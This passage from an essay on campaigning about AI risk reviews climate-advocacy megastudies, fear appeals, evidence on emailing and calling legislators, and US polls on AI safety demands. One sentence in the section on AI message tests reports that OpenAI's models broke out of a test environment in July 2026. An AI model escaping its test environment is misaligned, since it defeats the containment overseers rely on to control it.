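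Climate campaigners also disagree about a great deal, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that their movement holds together because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global heating. Groups worried about AI have no equivalent goal, and she suggested that they meet regularly to look for one. One possibility is a bill proposed by Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would ban new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would give residents the halt they want and give people who fear catastrophe some leverage over national law. But the groups would still have to agree on what the legislation should contain, and Understanding AI warns that residents who have stopped the data centre in their own neighbourhood may not stay involved long enough to settle that.

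## What must a message offer besides the danger?

People who believe a warning may still do nothing if they think their actions won't help. In an experiment with more than 31,000 Americans, the message that most consistently raised climate advocacy told people that campaigns had won before and that taking part would make them happier. It said little about the danger. An AI campaign could take the same approach, but it has fewer victories to cite, and there is much less evidence on messages about AI.

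### Fear and efficacy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, such as what people could do and why it would help, and when they recommended a one-time action. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, whereas in Witte's model they backfire when people see no effective way to respond.

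That is encouraging for campaigns that ask for a single email or signature. But most of the studies were about people's own health, where one person's act is enough. People asked to write to a legislator about AI need to know how, but they also need to believe that enough others will join them and that politicians will respond.

### Seventeen messages about climate change

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging collective action. Experts submitted ideas, and an advisory board ranked them without knowing who had proposed each one. The 31,324 participants were roughly matched to the American population by age, race and ethnicity, though 60% were women. Each person spent about five minutes on one of the messages or, in the control group, on a video about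 tying knots.

Everyone then had the same opportunities to act, in random order. The researchers grouped most of them into three indices:

| Index | What it included |
|---|---|
| Public awareness | Signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, committing to talk about climate change or join a march |
| Political | Signing a petition, writing to a representative, committing to support candidates who would act |
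| Financial | Giving money to an environmental organisation, committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels |

The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part, promising that acting would "boost your happiness and build deep connections with others". It raised the public awareness index by 10 points out of 100 (95% interval 8 to 12) and the political index by 6 (4 to 8).

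A message about purity did almost as well, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. It described American landscapes as sacred and included the line "We must fight against what is tainting our lands before it is too late." It produced the largest gain on the financial index, 6 points (4 to 9). A third message appealed to patriotism with the line "it is patriotic to conserve the country's natural resources". It did less well on the indices but best on letters to representatives.

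The supplement by Goldwert and Vlasceanu, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*, gives every message's gain over the control group, and the table shows eight of them. After correction for the number of comparisons, gains of 3.5 points or less in this table could be due to chance.

| Message | Public awareness | Political | Financial |
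|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 9.7 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Purity of American nature | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Americans' growing anger at inaction | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Stories arousing hope and anger | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Patriotism | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Benefits for jobs and health | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Shared guilt for past emissions | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

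The indices mix yes-or-no acts with promises on a scale from 0 to 100, so a gain of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 more people in every 100 acted.

The third message in the table is the closest to a conventional fear appeal. It described stronger hurricanes and failing food supplies, said that children and the poor would suffer most, and then explained that collective action could prevent this. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who helped design it, had earlier reported that dire messages can reduce belief in global warming because they contradict people's sense that the world is fair. This message avoided that problem and raised all three indices. But no group saw the threat without the remedy, so the experiment can't show how much the remedy added.

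Anger also seems to help, at least when the message tells people that others share it or pairs it with stories of success. In one story, residents protested outside a town hall until the authorities banned low-quality fuel and subsidised new stoves. In another, a senator blocked climate funding to protect his wife's job at a polluting company. Participants read both kinds of story, so the gain could come from the hope, the anger or the contrast between them. Guilt had no clear effect on any index.

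### Promises, money and letters

In the control group, 65% of people committed to joining climate marches, surely far more than would turn up. Two of the outcomes required more than a promise.

In one test, participants divided $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choices of 100 people picked at random. The control group gave away about $4.80 on average. The purity message raised this by about 70 cents (40 cents to $1), the message about efficacy and emotional benefits by about the same amount, and the threat message by about 50 cents. These choices are better evidence than promises, although people may be more generous with an unexpected bonus than with their wages, and each person had only a small chance of having their choice carried out.

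The other was a letter about climate change, which the researchers delivered to the participant's representative. In the published results, 41% of the control group wrote one, compared with about 47% of people who read the patriotic message. Their odds of writing were 1.27 times those of the control group (1.12 to 1.46). The message about efficacy and emotional benefits had no clear effect on whether people wrote, but it raised the share who wrote in favour of climate action from about 34% to 38%.

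These gains may largely reflect who stayed in the survey. The margin of error for the 41% fits a group of about 1,700 people, but only 1,383 people in the control group reached the opportunities to act. The analysis therefore seems to count people who left earlier as having decided not to write. The last column below shows the estimated share of letter writers among those who reached that point.

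| Message | Got as far as the requests | Wrote, of all who started | Wrote, of those who got that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1,383 of 1,739 | 41% | 52% |
| Patriotism | 1,529 of 1,743 | 47% | 54% |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | 1,543 of 1,739 | 46% | 52% |
| Efficacy and emotional benefits | 1,537 of 1,742 | 43% | 49% |
| Writing to a child in the future | 1,194 of 1,733 | 37% | 53% |

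When only people who stayed in the survey are counted, the patriotic message's lead falls from 6 points to 2, which could easily be chance. Writing to a child, one of the leading exercises in Vlasceanu and colleagues' 63-country study, had appeared to discourage people from writing to politicians, but this seems to be because it made more of them leave the survey. The recalculation is rough, because the people who stayed may differ from one group to another, but it leaves little firm evidence that any of these messages made people more likely to write to politicians.

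Uneven dropout also weakens the main results. About 73% of the group that read about efficacy and emotional benefits completed the outcome questions, compared with 61% of the control group. Goldwert and Vlasceanu calculated the effects under the best and worst cases for this dropout. They ranged from a gain of 1 point to a gain of 15 for public awareness, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 12 for political advocacy. The message therefore probably increased public advocacy, but the case for political action is weaker. Among people who saw the petition, about 33% of the message group said they had signed it, compared with 28% of the control group, which gives some support for an effect on political action.

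### Democrats and Republicans

Among Democrats, the message about efficacy and emotional benefits was again the strongest on two indices, raising public awareness advocacy by 9 points (6 to 13) and political advocacy by 4 (2 to 7). Most messages had little effect on Republicans. The main exception was the purity message, which raised their financial advocacy by 7 points (2 to 11).

Goldwert and colleagues point to earlier research in which American conservatives valued purity and sanctity more than liberals did. That may explain the result, but the message also appealed heavily to religion and national pride. It called the national parks "God's gift to us", showed photographs of polluted mountains and burning sequoias, and asked people whether these disgusted them. Republicans could have responded to any of these elements. With only about 360 Republicans per group, the experiment may also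 have been too small to detect modest effects of the other messages.

Campaigners on AI risk have no equivalent of Yosemite to protect. They might instead describe childhood or friendship as something to keep free of machines. In focus groups run by Engagious, participants responded better to the word "dehumanising" than to a claim that AI makes people stupid, which is weak evidence that this could work. But that message would be about a different kind of loss and would need to be tested separately.

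### Why the leading message may have worked

In the message about efficacy and emotional benefits, people answered whether each of four actions helped: sharing a video, writing to an official, giving money and marching. They then read an explanation that it did. Anyone who answered that sharing a video or giving money was useless read "Wrong!" before the explanation.

The explanations gave participants several kinds of encouragement before any requests appeared. Participants learned that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many people assume that only 60% do. They also learned about a victory by the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that had helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. A video then showed the energy of a climate march, and participants described a friendship they had made through climate action or imagined making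 one.

In Riker and Ordeshook's terms, the victory should raise the perceived chance that acting matters (p), while friendship and happiness raise the value of taking part (D). Learning that most people agree could raise p by making success look more likely, or D by making acting feel like the normal thing to do.

Goldwert and Vlasceanu tried to separate the effects of the two main parts of the message in a second experiment with 1,986 people. Some participants read only about efficacy, some only about the emotional benefits, and others about both, with or without a writing exercise. The table shows the gain over the control group in points out of 100. The figures for emotional benefits alone, and for efficacy alone on marching, are calculated from the published comparisons.

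| Message | Willingness to march | Willingness to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotional benefits only | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Both, without writing | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Both, with writing | 7.3 | 7.0 |

Neither ingredient alone had a clear effect on marching, but the two together did. For leaving a bank, the combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains. Friendship may matter more for an activity that people do together, but that is a guess made after seeing the results. The writing exercise added nothing, so leaflets, which can't make people write, may not need it. All of these results concern what people said they intended to do.

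The second experiment didn't separate the parts of the efficacy message. People who read it still got the facts about other Americans, the victory and the corrections together. The message also praised the kinds of action participants were about to be offered. This may have helped a great deal, since someone who has just read that letters work has an obvious reason to write one. A campaign can do the same by explaining why its request will help, but the result doesn't show that a general feeling of hope would be enough.

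A statistical analysis in the first experiment attributed much of the gain in public advocacy to people's belief that their own actions could help. That belief probably mattered, but the survey measured it after people had decided whether to act, so the decision may also have strengthened the belief. For example, someone who has just signed a petition may become more convinced that petitions work.

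Another video explained that the oil company BP had popularised the "carbon footprint", and that people should organise instead. It raised public and political advocacy by 3 to 4 points. A video explaining three climate policies had no clear effect on any index. The reason may be that it told people what a government should do without convincing them that ordinary people could make it happen.

How long the effects last is unknown. The researchers invited people back after two weeks and found no remaining effects, but only about a quarter returned, leaving around 457 in a typical group. With so few people, they had at most a 62% chance of detecting even the strongest effect if it had faded at the expected rate, and only a 6% chance at some plausible rates. A campaign would therefore be wise to make its request immediately after the message.

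### Tests of messages about AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing these ingredients with AI. The institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, focused mainly on bias, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrests were concentrated there. It tested 32 short messages on 7,867 American adults in three surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, but didn't publish the results until May 2026. The surveys began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and ended a few months later.

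Participants read either one message, for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions. Several messages seemed to appeal to hope, anger or both. One promised that "together, we can create a better future", another attacked companies for putting profits above the public, and others did both. A later message said the wealthy had rigged the system and called on people to hold them accountable. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone felt hopeful or angry.

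FrameWorks Institute's surveys measured collective efficacy, for example by asking whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". They also covered support for policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies. But the results the institute published in support of its advice concern only people's understanding of AI and bias. It reports no gain in collective efficacy or policy support from any of the 32 messages. An organisation looking for effective messages would have had good reason to publish such gains, so there may well have been none. Without a published null result, though, we can't tell how large an effect the surveys could rule out.

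The published effects are modest. Saying that AI "echoes" society's biases had no clear effect on whether people thought biased AI causes harm. When the message added that AI echoes the interests of the powerful, agreement was 6.5% higher than in the control group. Describing AI as amplifying society's biases reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4%. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, about eight results would pass the usual significance test by chance, and the institute describes no correction for this.

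FrameWorks Institute also recommends appealing to justice, the idea that everyone deserves impartial treatment. In its surveys, this appeal helped people see that biased AI harms poor communities and people of colour. In its interviews, messages about power led participants to suggest regulation and greater openness about data. The messages changed how people understood a problem and talked about solving it, but neither the surveys nor the interviews tested whether people would take an action such as signing a petition.

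In focus groups and interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, people who thought AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious, and they began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. The institute counts this as a success because it turned the conversation to harms happening now. The message may also have reduced fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome, though partly by making the danger seem unreal. That makes the finding awkward for campaigners who fear a loss of control.

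Those two effects don't have to go together. An AI system doesn't need to be conscious to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A message could say that companies choose what to build, that governments can regulate them, and that the systems may become uncontrollable if nobody regulates the companies. This keeps the part of the institute's advice that gives people something to influence, without telling them there is little to fear.

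No experiment described here directly varied fatalism about AI. The closest is Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study, in which a chatbot that explained the impact of one person's action did about as well as one that aroused moral outrage.

### Victories that an AI campaign can truthfully cite

Climate campaigners can draw on decades of victories. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which over a quarter of the fossil fuel projects that met social resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed. AI campaigners have fewer victories to cite, and each supports a narrower claim.

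| Victory | What a message could say | What it should not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes on data centres in November 2026 | Voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures, although the industry heavily outspent them | That the votes made AI models safer |
| The US Senate's vote on state AI laws in 2025 | 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on such laws | That public pressure alone decided it |
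| ControlAI's work in Britain | A team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly | That those measures became law |
| The ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Consumers boycotted products, companies began to phase them out, and governments then agreed a worldwide ban | That AI would be as easy to replace |

The data centre votes are the best match for the climate message, because ordinary people acted and their action led directly to the result. The votes suit a campaign about electricity bills or local control better than one about extinction.

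Citing victories from other causes may also be less persuasive. One of the 17 climate messages used the women's rights movement and the ban on CFCs to show that individuals can start large changes. It raised public awareness advocacy by 5 points, about half as much as the leading message, and had no clear effect on political or financial advocacy. It also left out the pleasure of taking part, so the borrowed examples may not be why it did worse. But an AI campaign whose only examples come from other movements probably won't match the leading climate message.

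The emotional half of that message should be easier to transfer, since people can make friends in a campaign about almost anything. But the promise of friendship has to be true. An organisation that only sends emails can't honestly promise company the way a volunteer in a city with a lively local group can. In the second climate experiment, the promise of friendship did little without evidence that the action would work. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told reporters there was nothing he could do to control AI, would probably need to hear about a victory before an invitation to meet new people.

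## What should people be asked to do and to demand?

Contacting a state legislator about a particular bill is the best-tested request an AI campaign could make. In two American field experiments, legislators were more likely to vote for a bill after constituents emailed or phoned them about it. The evidence on what to demand is weaker. Most Americans favour safety tests and binding standards, and fewer choose a pause. Support for a ban on more powerful AI ranges from 21% to 63%, depending on which alternative pollsters offer. No experiment has compared how many people take action in support of each demand.

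### Emails and calls to legislators

In the first experiment, published in 2009, Daniel Bergan, a communication scholar at Michigan State University, randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence, those legislators received about three emails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the rest. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which may help explain why so few emails had an effect.

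Phone calls also worked in Michigan in 2011. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state legislators to a control group or to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. The calls, in favor of a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy, made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The 65-call group seemed to respond slightly less than the 22- and 33-call groups. That difference could be chance, but a campaign may gain more by spreading its calls across many legislators than by directing them all at one.

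These effects may be smaller for AI. Few other groups were campaigning on the Michigan bill, whereas legislators considering an AI bill will also hear from AI companies. Each experiment covered only one bill in one state, and Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the estimates are imprecise. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, acknowledged that researchers still know relatively little about advocacy campaigns.

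Congress is also harder to influence, because each member was already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote takes, on average, about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, though the plausible range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million. By these estimates, an email to a Michigan legislator is about 130 times as likely to change the outcome as an email to Congress. Someone who values a testing law at $10,000 would get an expected benefit of about 59 cents from emailing the Michigan legislator and less than half a cent from emailing Congress.

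Sending a form letter takes about two minutes, and writing a personal one takes roughly ten times as long. In a 2011 survey, senior congressional staff gave most weight to visits in person, followed by personal messages, lobbyists and form letters. Staff had an obvious reason to flatter constituents, but the order is plausible. A sack of letters used to show that many voters cared enough to write, but software now makes it almost effortless to produce thousands of emails. Chatbots weaken the signal further because they can make every letter look personal. Still, the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters, so form letters can work where legislators receive few of them.

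### Visits, donations and marches

Visits seem to influence legislators most, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In four field experiments described in the same review, lobbyists met state legislators and had no clear effect on their positions. They met each legislator only once or twice, and lobbying may depend on longer relationships. The lobbyists also weren't constituents, so the result is weak evidence about what a group of worried parents could achieve.

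Campaign donors find it easier to get meetings with congressional officials. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. All the members had given money to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a randomly chosen group of offices. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. Scholars Strategy Network points out that these were not famous donors whom the offices already knew. The experiment measured access to officials, not how they voted, and giving money to an AI safety organisation wouldn't make someone a campaign donor.

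Researchers can't easily assign people to marches, so Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) used differences in rainfall to study the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places. Where the weather was dry and the rallies were larger, members of Congress later voted more conservatively and Republicans won more votes in 2010. The Tea Party grew quickly within a large existing party, and an AI movement can't count on doing the same.

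| Act | Cost to the participant | Evidence of an effect on legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | Seconds | None from these experiments |
| Send a ready-written email | About 2 minutes | 20 points more support in New Hampshire |
| Write a personal letter | About 20 minutes | Congressional staff say it counts for more than a form letter |
| Make a phone call | A few minutes | 12 points more support in Michigan |
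| Visit a legislator | Hours, perhaps travel | Staff rank it first, but lobbyists' visits had no clear effect |
| Join a march | Hours, perhaps some risk | Larger Tea Party rallies led to more conservative votes |
| Donate to a candidate | Money | Easier access, with no test of votes |
| Recruit others | Minutes, perhaps embarrassment | Indirect, through the messages that recruits send |

### How to make the request

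The Michigan organisers made it very easy for people to call their legislators. Their script told the story of Matt Epling, a middle school pupil who killed himself after older students assaulted him, and explained what the bill would change. The organiser then offered to connect the listener to their legislator immediately, for free, and suggested what to say. Bergan and Cole used the same script throughout, so their experiment can't show which of these features helped.

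AI campaigns often make a vaguer request. *Writing Your Representatives* lists letter-writing tools from ControlAI and the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The letters from both expressed general concern about AI without naming a bill, so a legislator who agreed had nothing specific to vote for.

A mass email can persuade existing supporters to write to their members of Parliament. In summer 2019, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues ran an experiment with People's Vote, Britain's main campaign against Brexit, on 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with the campaign (*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*). Emails pointing supporters to a "Write to your MP" tool led more of them to use it. But these people had already joined the campaign's mailing list, and Brexit dominated British politics at the time, so an email about AI to strangers would probably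 do worse.

Building a relationship with people before asking them to act can also help. The political scientist Hahrie Han (2016) ran field experiments with three American civic associations. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association had created what she called a relational context, treating them as individuals it wanted to know instead of sending only a standard appeal. This takes organisers' time, so it makes most sense for requests that need commitment, such as running a local group. It isn't practical for a campaign that needs 10,000 emails within a few days.

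Campaigns can also ask people to plan when and how they will act. Before Pennsylvania's presidential primary in 2008, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask some voters what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout rose by about 4 percentage points among the people the callers reached, while an ordinary reminder had no clear effect. The gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, perhaps because couples and families already make such plans together.

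Planning should help more when people have to act later, for example by attending a hearing next Tuesday, than when they can act at once. That may be why chatbots that helped people plan did no better than the others in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, where the petition appeared straight after the conversation.

### Asking people to recruit others

People are also more willing to act when others will see them do it. J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA* describes an experiment by the economists Lucy Page and Hannah Ruebeck with about 21,000 participants. In the first stage, 8,937 Democrats could use a form in the survey to email Congress about climate change. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants would happen if they sent the email.

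| What participants learned | Share who emailed Congress |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 31% |
| Up to ten later participants would hear about the email, but only after making their own decision | 44% |
| Up to ten later participants would hear about it first and receive an invitation to join in | 47% |

Of the 16-point gain, 13 points came from knowing that others would find out and 3 from the chance to influence them. Asking supporters to recruit their friends may therefore work partly because supporters then know that their friends will notice what they do.

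In *Reaching across the aisle*, an earlier draft, Page and Ruebeck (2023) found that an invitation from a Democrat made people who leaned Democratic 5.8 percentage points more likely to email Congress and people who leaned Republican 2.1 points more likely. Without an invitation, about 25% of the Democratic-leaning group and 8% of the Republican-leaning group sent emails, so the invitation raised each group's rate by roughly a quarter.

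Democrats preferred to recruit other Democrats, even though everyone in the study accepted that humans cause climate change. The chance to influence another Democrat made them 5 percentage points more likely to start the process of emailing Congress, compared with 1.7 points for the chance to influence a Republican. When they could hide their politics, they revealed them to 91% of Democrats but only 34% of the Republicans who would see the profile before deciding. The 2023 draft explained the preference entirely by Democrats' accurate belief that Republicans would respond less. J-PAL, summarising the 2025 version, adds that dislike of the other party contributed.

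The senders were unusually politically active. 73% had contacted an elected official within the previous two years, while Page and Ruebeck cite a survey in which 23% of Americans had done so in the past year. The senders were also strangers to the people they invited, and an invitation from a friend might well be more persuasive. Republicans and Democrats disagree less about AI than about climate change, so recruiting across party lines may be easier for an AI campaign. The experiment included no Republican senders, but it would be sensible for an organiser in a mixed district to find some.

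### Telling people how many others will come

Promising a big crowd, as organisers often do, can discourage people from coming. Before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) asked students whether they planned to march and how many others they expected to join. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who had underestimated this number became less likely to march, and those who had overestimated it became more likely to. The study measured behaviour as well as intentions, since students reported afterwards whether they had gone.

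Two studies by Anselm Hager and colleagues found different effects of telling people how many others were expected to take part. In the first, from 2022, they gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement in Germany either a high or a low official estimate of turnout at an upcoming protest. Left-leaning supporters became more willing to attend when they expected a larger protest of their own side, while right-leaning supporters became less willing. Hager and colleagues suggested that company mattered more to people on the left. The experiment measured only intentions. In the second, from 2023, party canvassers canvassed less after learning that more of their colleagues planned to take part than they had thought.

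Riker and Ordeshook's formula helps explain why the effect can go either way. A bigger crowd can raise the value of taking part (D), because people enjoy the company, and can lower the cost (C), because the police can't arrest everyone. Its effect on the chance of making a difference (p) depends on how many people the protest needs. Suppose a council will reconsider a data centre only if 100 residents turn up. Someone who expects 20 others has little reason to go, someone who expects 99 has a strong one, and someone who expects 500 can stay at home without changing the result. The Hong Kong march was a large annual event, so many students may have felt like the person who expects 500.

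News about friends may work differently from news about crowds. Page and Ruebeck cite experiments in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted, and turnout rose among both the users and their friends. News that many people agree with a cause differs from both, because agreement doesn't mean that others will act. An AI campaign can therefore tell people that most voters want safety tests and also, if it's true, that tomorrow's hearing is short of speakers.

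### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Petitions are easy to sign, and organisers hope that people who sign will later do more. The classic evidence is an experiment published in 1966, in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks before to display a small sign about safe driving. Even an earlier petition about keeping California beautiful raised agreement to about 47%. Each group was small, and later studies found a much weaker effect on average.

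A small act can also replace a larger one. Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza (2014) found that people who showed token support for a cause in public later gave less help than people who did so in private. The researchers argued that public support satisfies the wish to look good, whereas private support leads people to see themselves as caring. The difference was smaller among people who already felt close to the cause.

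Publicity made many more of Page and Ruebeck's participants send the first email, but it may make people less likely to take a second step. A campaign could ask people to act privately first and to recruit others later. The later request matters too. Freedman and Fraser went back to the same households with a second request, whereas many petitions end with a thank-you page. Activists usually progress from low-risk to riskier activities, but this doesn't show that the early activities lead to the later ones, since the keenest people may do both.

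### How much support each demand has

American polls from 2025 and 2026 found majority support for most limits on AI, but the pollsters asked different questions.

| Demand | What the pollster asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Agree or disagree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| Proof of safety | Whether companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe" before release | 76% | 12% |
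| More regulation | Whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" | 74% said no | 13% said yes |
| Testing | Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Pause and ban | Support or oppose a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Slowdown | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
| Pause | AI is "good enough" and should be paused, or should continue for its benefits | 48% | 31% |

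The off switch and testing figures come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Demand Progress asked about proof of safety in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), and Quinnipiac University's March poll (2026) asked about regulation. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the pause and ban, as Common Dreams reported. The slowdown figures come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The last row comes from Politico's September poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

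In a September 2026 poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The firm defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. In 2023, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The questions differ too much to show whether opposition has fallen.

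Testing appeals equally to both parties. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory tests before release. Support for a pause was more divided in Politico's poll, where 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted one, compared with 44% of Trump voters. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Republican pollster found support for government safety tests among 85% of likely voters in Iowa and 87% in Ohio.

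A pause also has substantial support abroad. When Politico asked its question in six countries, support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

### Why the results depend on the question

In its survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about the same kinds of ban twice, with a different alternative each time, and the answers show how much the alternative matters.

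| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| A local data centre | A data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| | A data centre with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Many people who choose a ban therefore seem to be objecting to having no rules. A campaign for a pause can truthfully cite 63% support, but if a legislature also considers mandatory standards, most of those supporters will probably prefer the standards.

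The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Support was highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, and lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. The policies differed as well as the wordings, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which researchers call agreement bias. This probably inflates the 86% support for an off switch, because the question asked people to agree or disagree and mentioned no downside. If 20 of every 100 respondents would agree with anything, then 66 of the other 80, or about 83%, really want an off switch. That would still be a majority, but a gap of a few points between support for an off switch and support for another demand would mean little. The question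 also didn't specify a mechanism, so people who support the general idea may disagree on the law, which could involve anything from cutting a data centre's power to licensing the chips.

The share of people who say they don't know also affects the comparison. If we leave them out, support rises to 81% for the Reuters/Ipsos slowdown, 73% for the Data for Progress pause and ban, and 61% for Politico's pause. The slowdown then looks like the most popular of the three, although with them included its 55% was well below the 68% for the pause and ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

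Sponsors can influence even an honest poll by choosing its questions and which answers to publish. The AI Policy Institute says it educates the public about the urgent need for AI oversight, and its sister organisation campaigns for AI policies. The institute's "no regulation" option made users responsible for any illegal activity, a position few voters would find attractive. Demand Progress is also an advocacy group, and the memo on the Iowa and Ohio poll didn't say who paid for it.

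Pollsters without an obvious stake have also found strong support for regulation in general. Besides Quinnipiac's 74%, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Support can survive counterarguments. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities in both parties favoured five proposed AI rules even though they were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation.

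The details of the bill behind the Data for Progress poll could still reduce support. The bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). This is a lower bar than Bryson Gillette's "nearly everything", and opponents could argue that some existing models already meet it. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. That threshold is close to estimates for GPT-4, Leicht's example of an outdated limit.

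### Whether support for a demand leads to action

Nobody has directly tested whether people act more for the demands they support most. In the Iowa and Ohio poll, more than 70% of voters said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. But people often overestimate what they will do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

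A popular demand could produce less action than an unpopular one. Almost everyone can agree to an off switch without feeling they need to fight for it. The 21% who chose a ban over mandatory standards may care more, and a campaign needs only a small fraction of them to write letters. But they may also doubt that a ban will pass and decide that writing is pointless.

A campaign with a large mailing list could cheaply test which demand moves the most people to act. It could send each supporter the same email with one randomly chosen demand (safety tests, a pause or a ban on superintelligence) and count how many people write to their legislator after receiving each version. It would learn more by also recording how the legislators respond, because they may be least willing to support the demand that produces the most letters.

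The demand also affects whether a letter can achieve anything soon. Bergan's two experiments concerned bills that legislators were about to vote on. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in November 2026, so supporters could ask members of Congress to co-sponsor it but not yet to vote for it. A state bill on safety testing might come to a vote within weeks, in a legislature where a few dozen calls have changed votes.

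## Does it matter who delivers the message?

In the experiments described here that changed only a message's stated source, the source made almost no difference to how much people changed their minds. But none of them attributed the message to a politician or a chief executive, the messengers who seem most likely to divide people over AI. Campaigns on AI risk often quote chief executives and other experts, whose warnings have done badly in tests, and American Democrats and Republicans now disagree about how serious the danger is.

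### The same words from different sources

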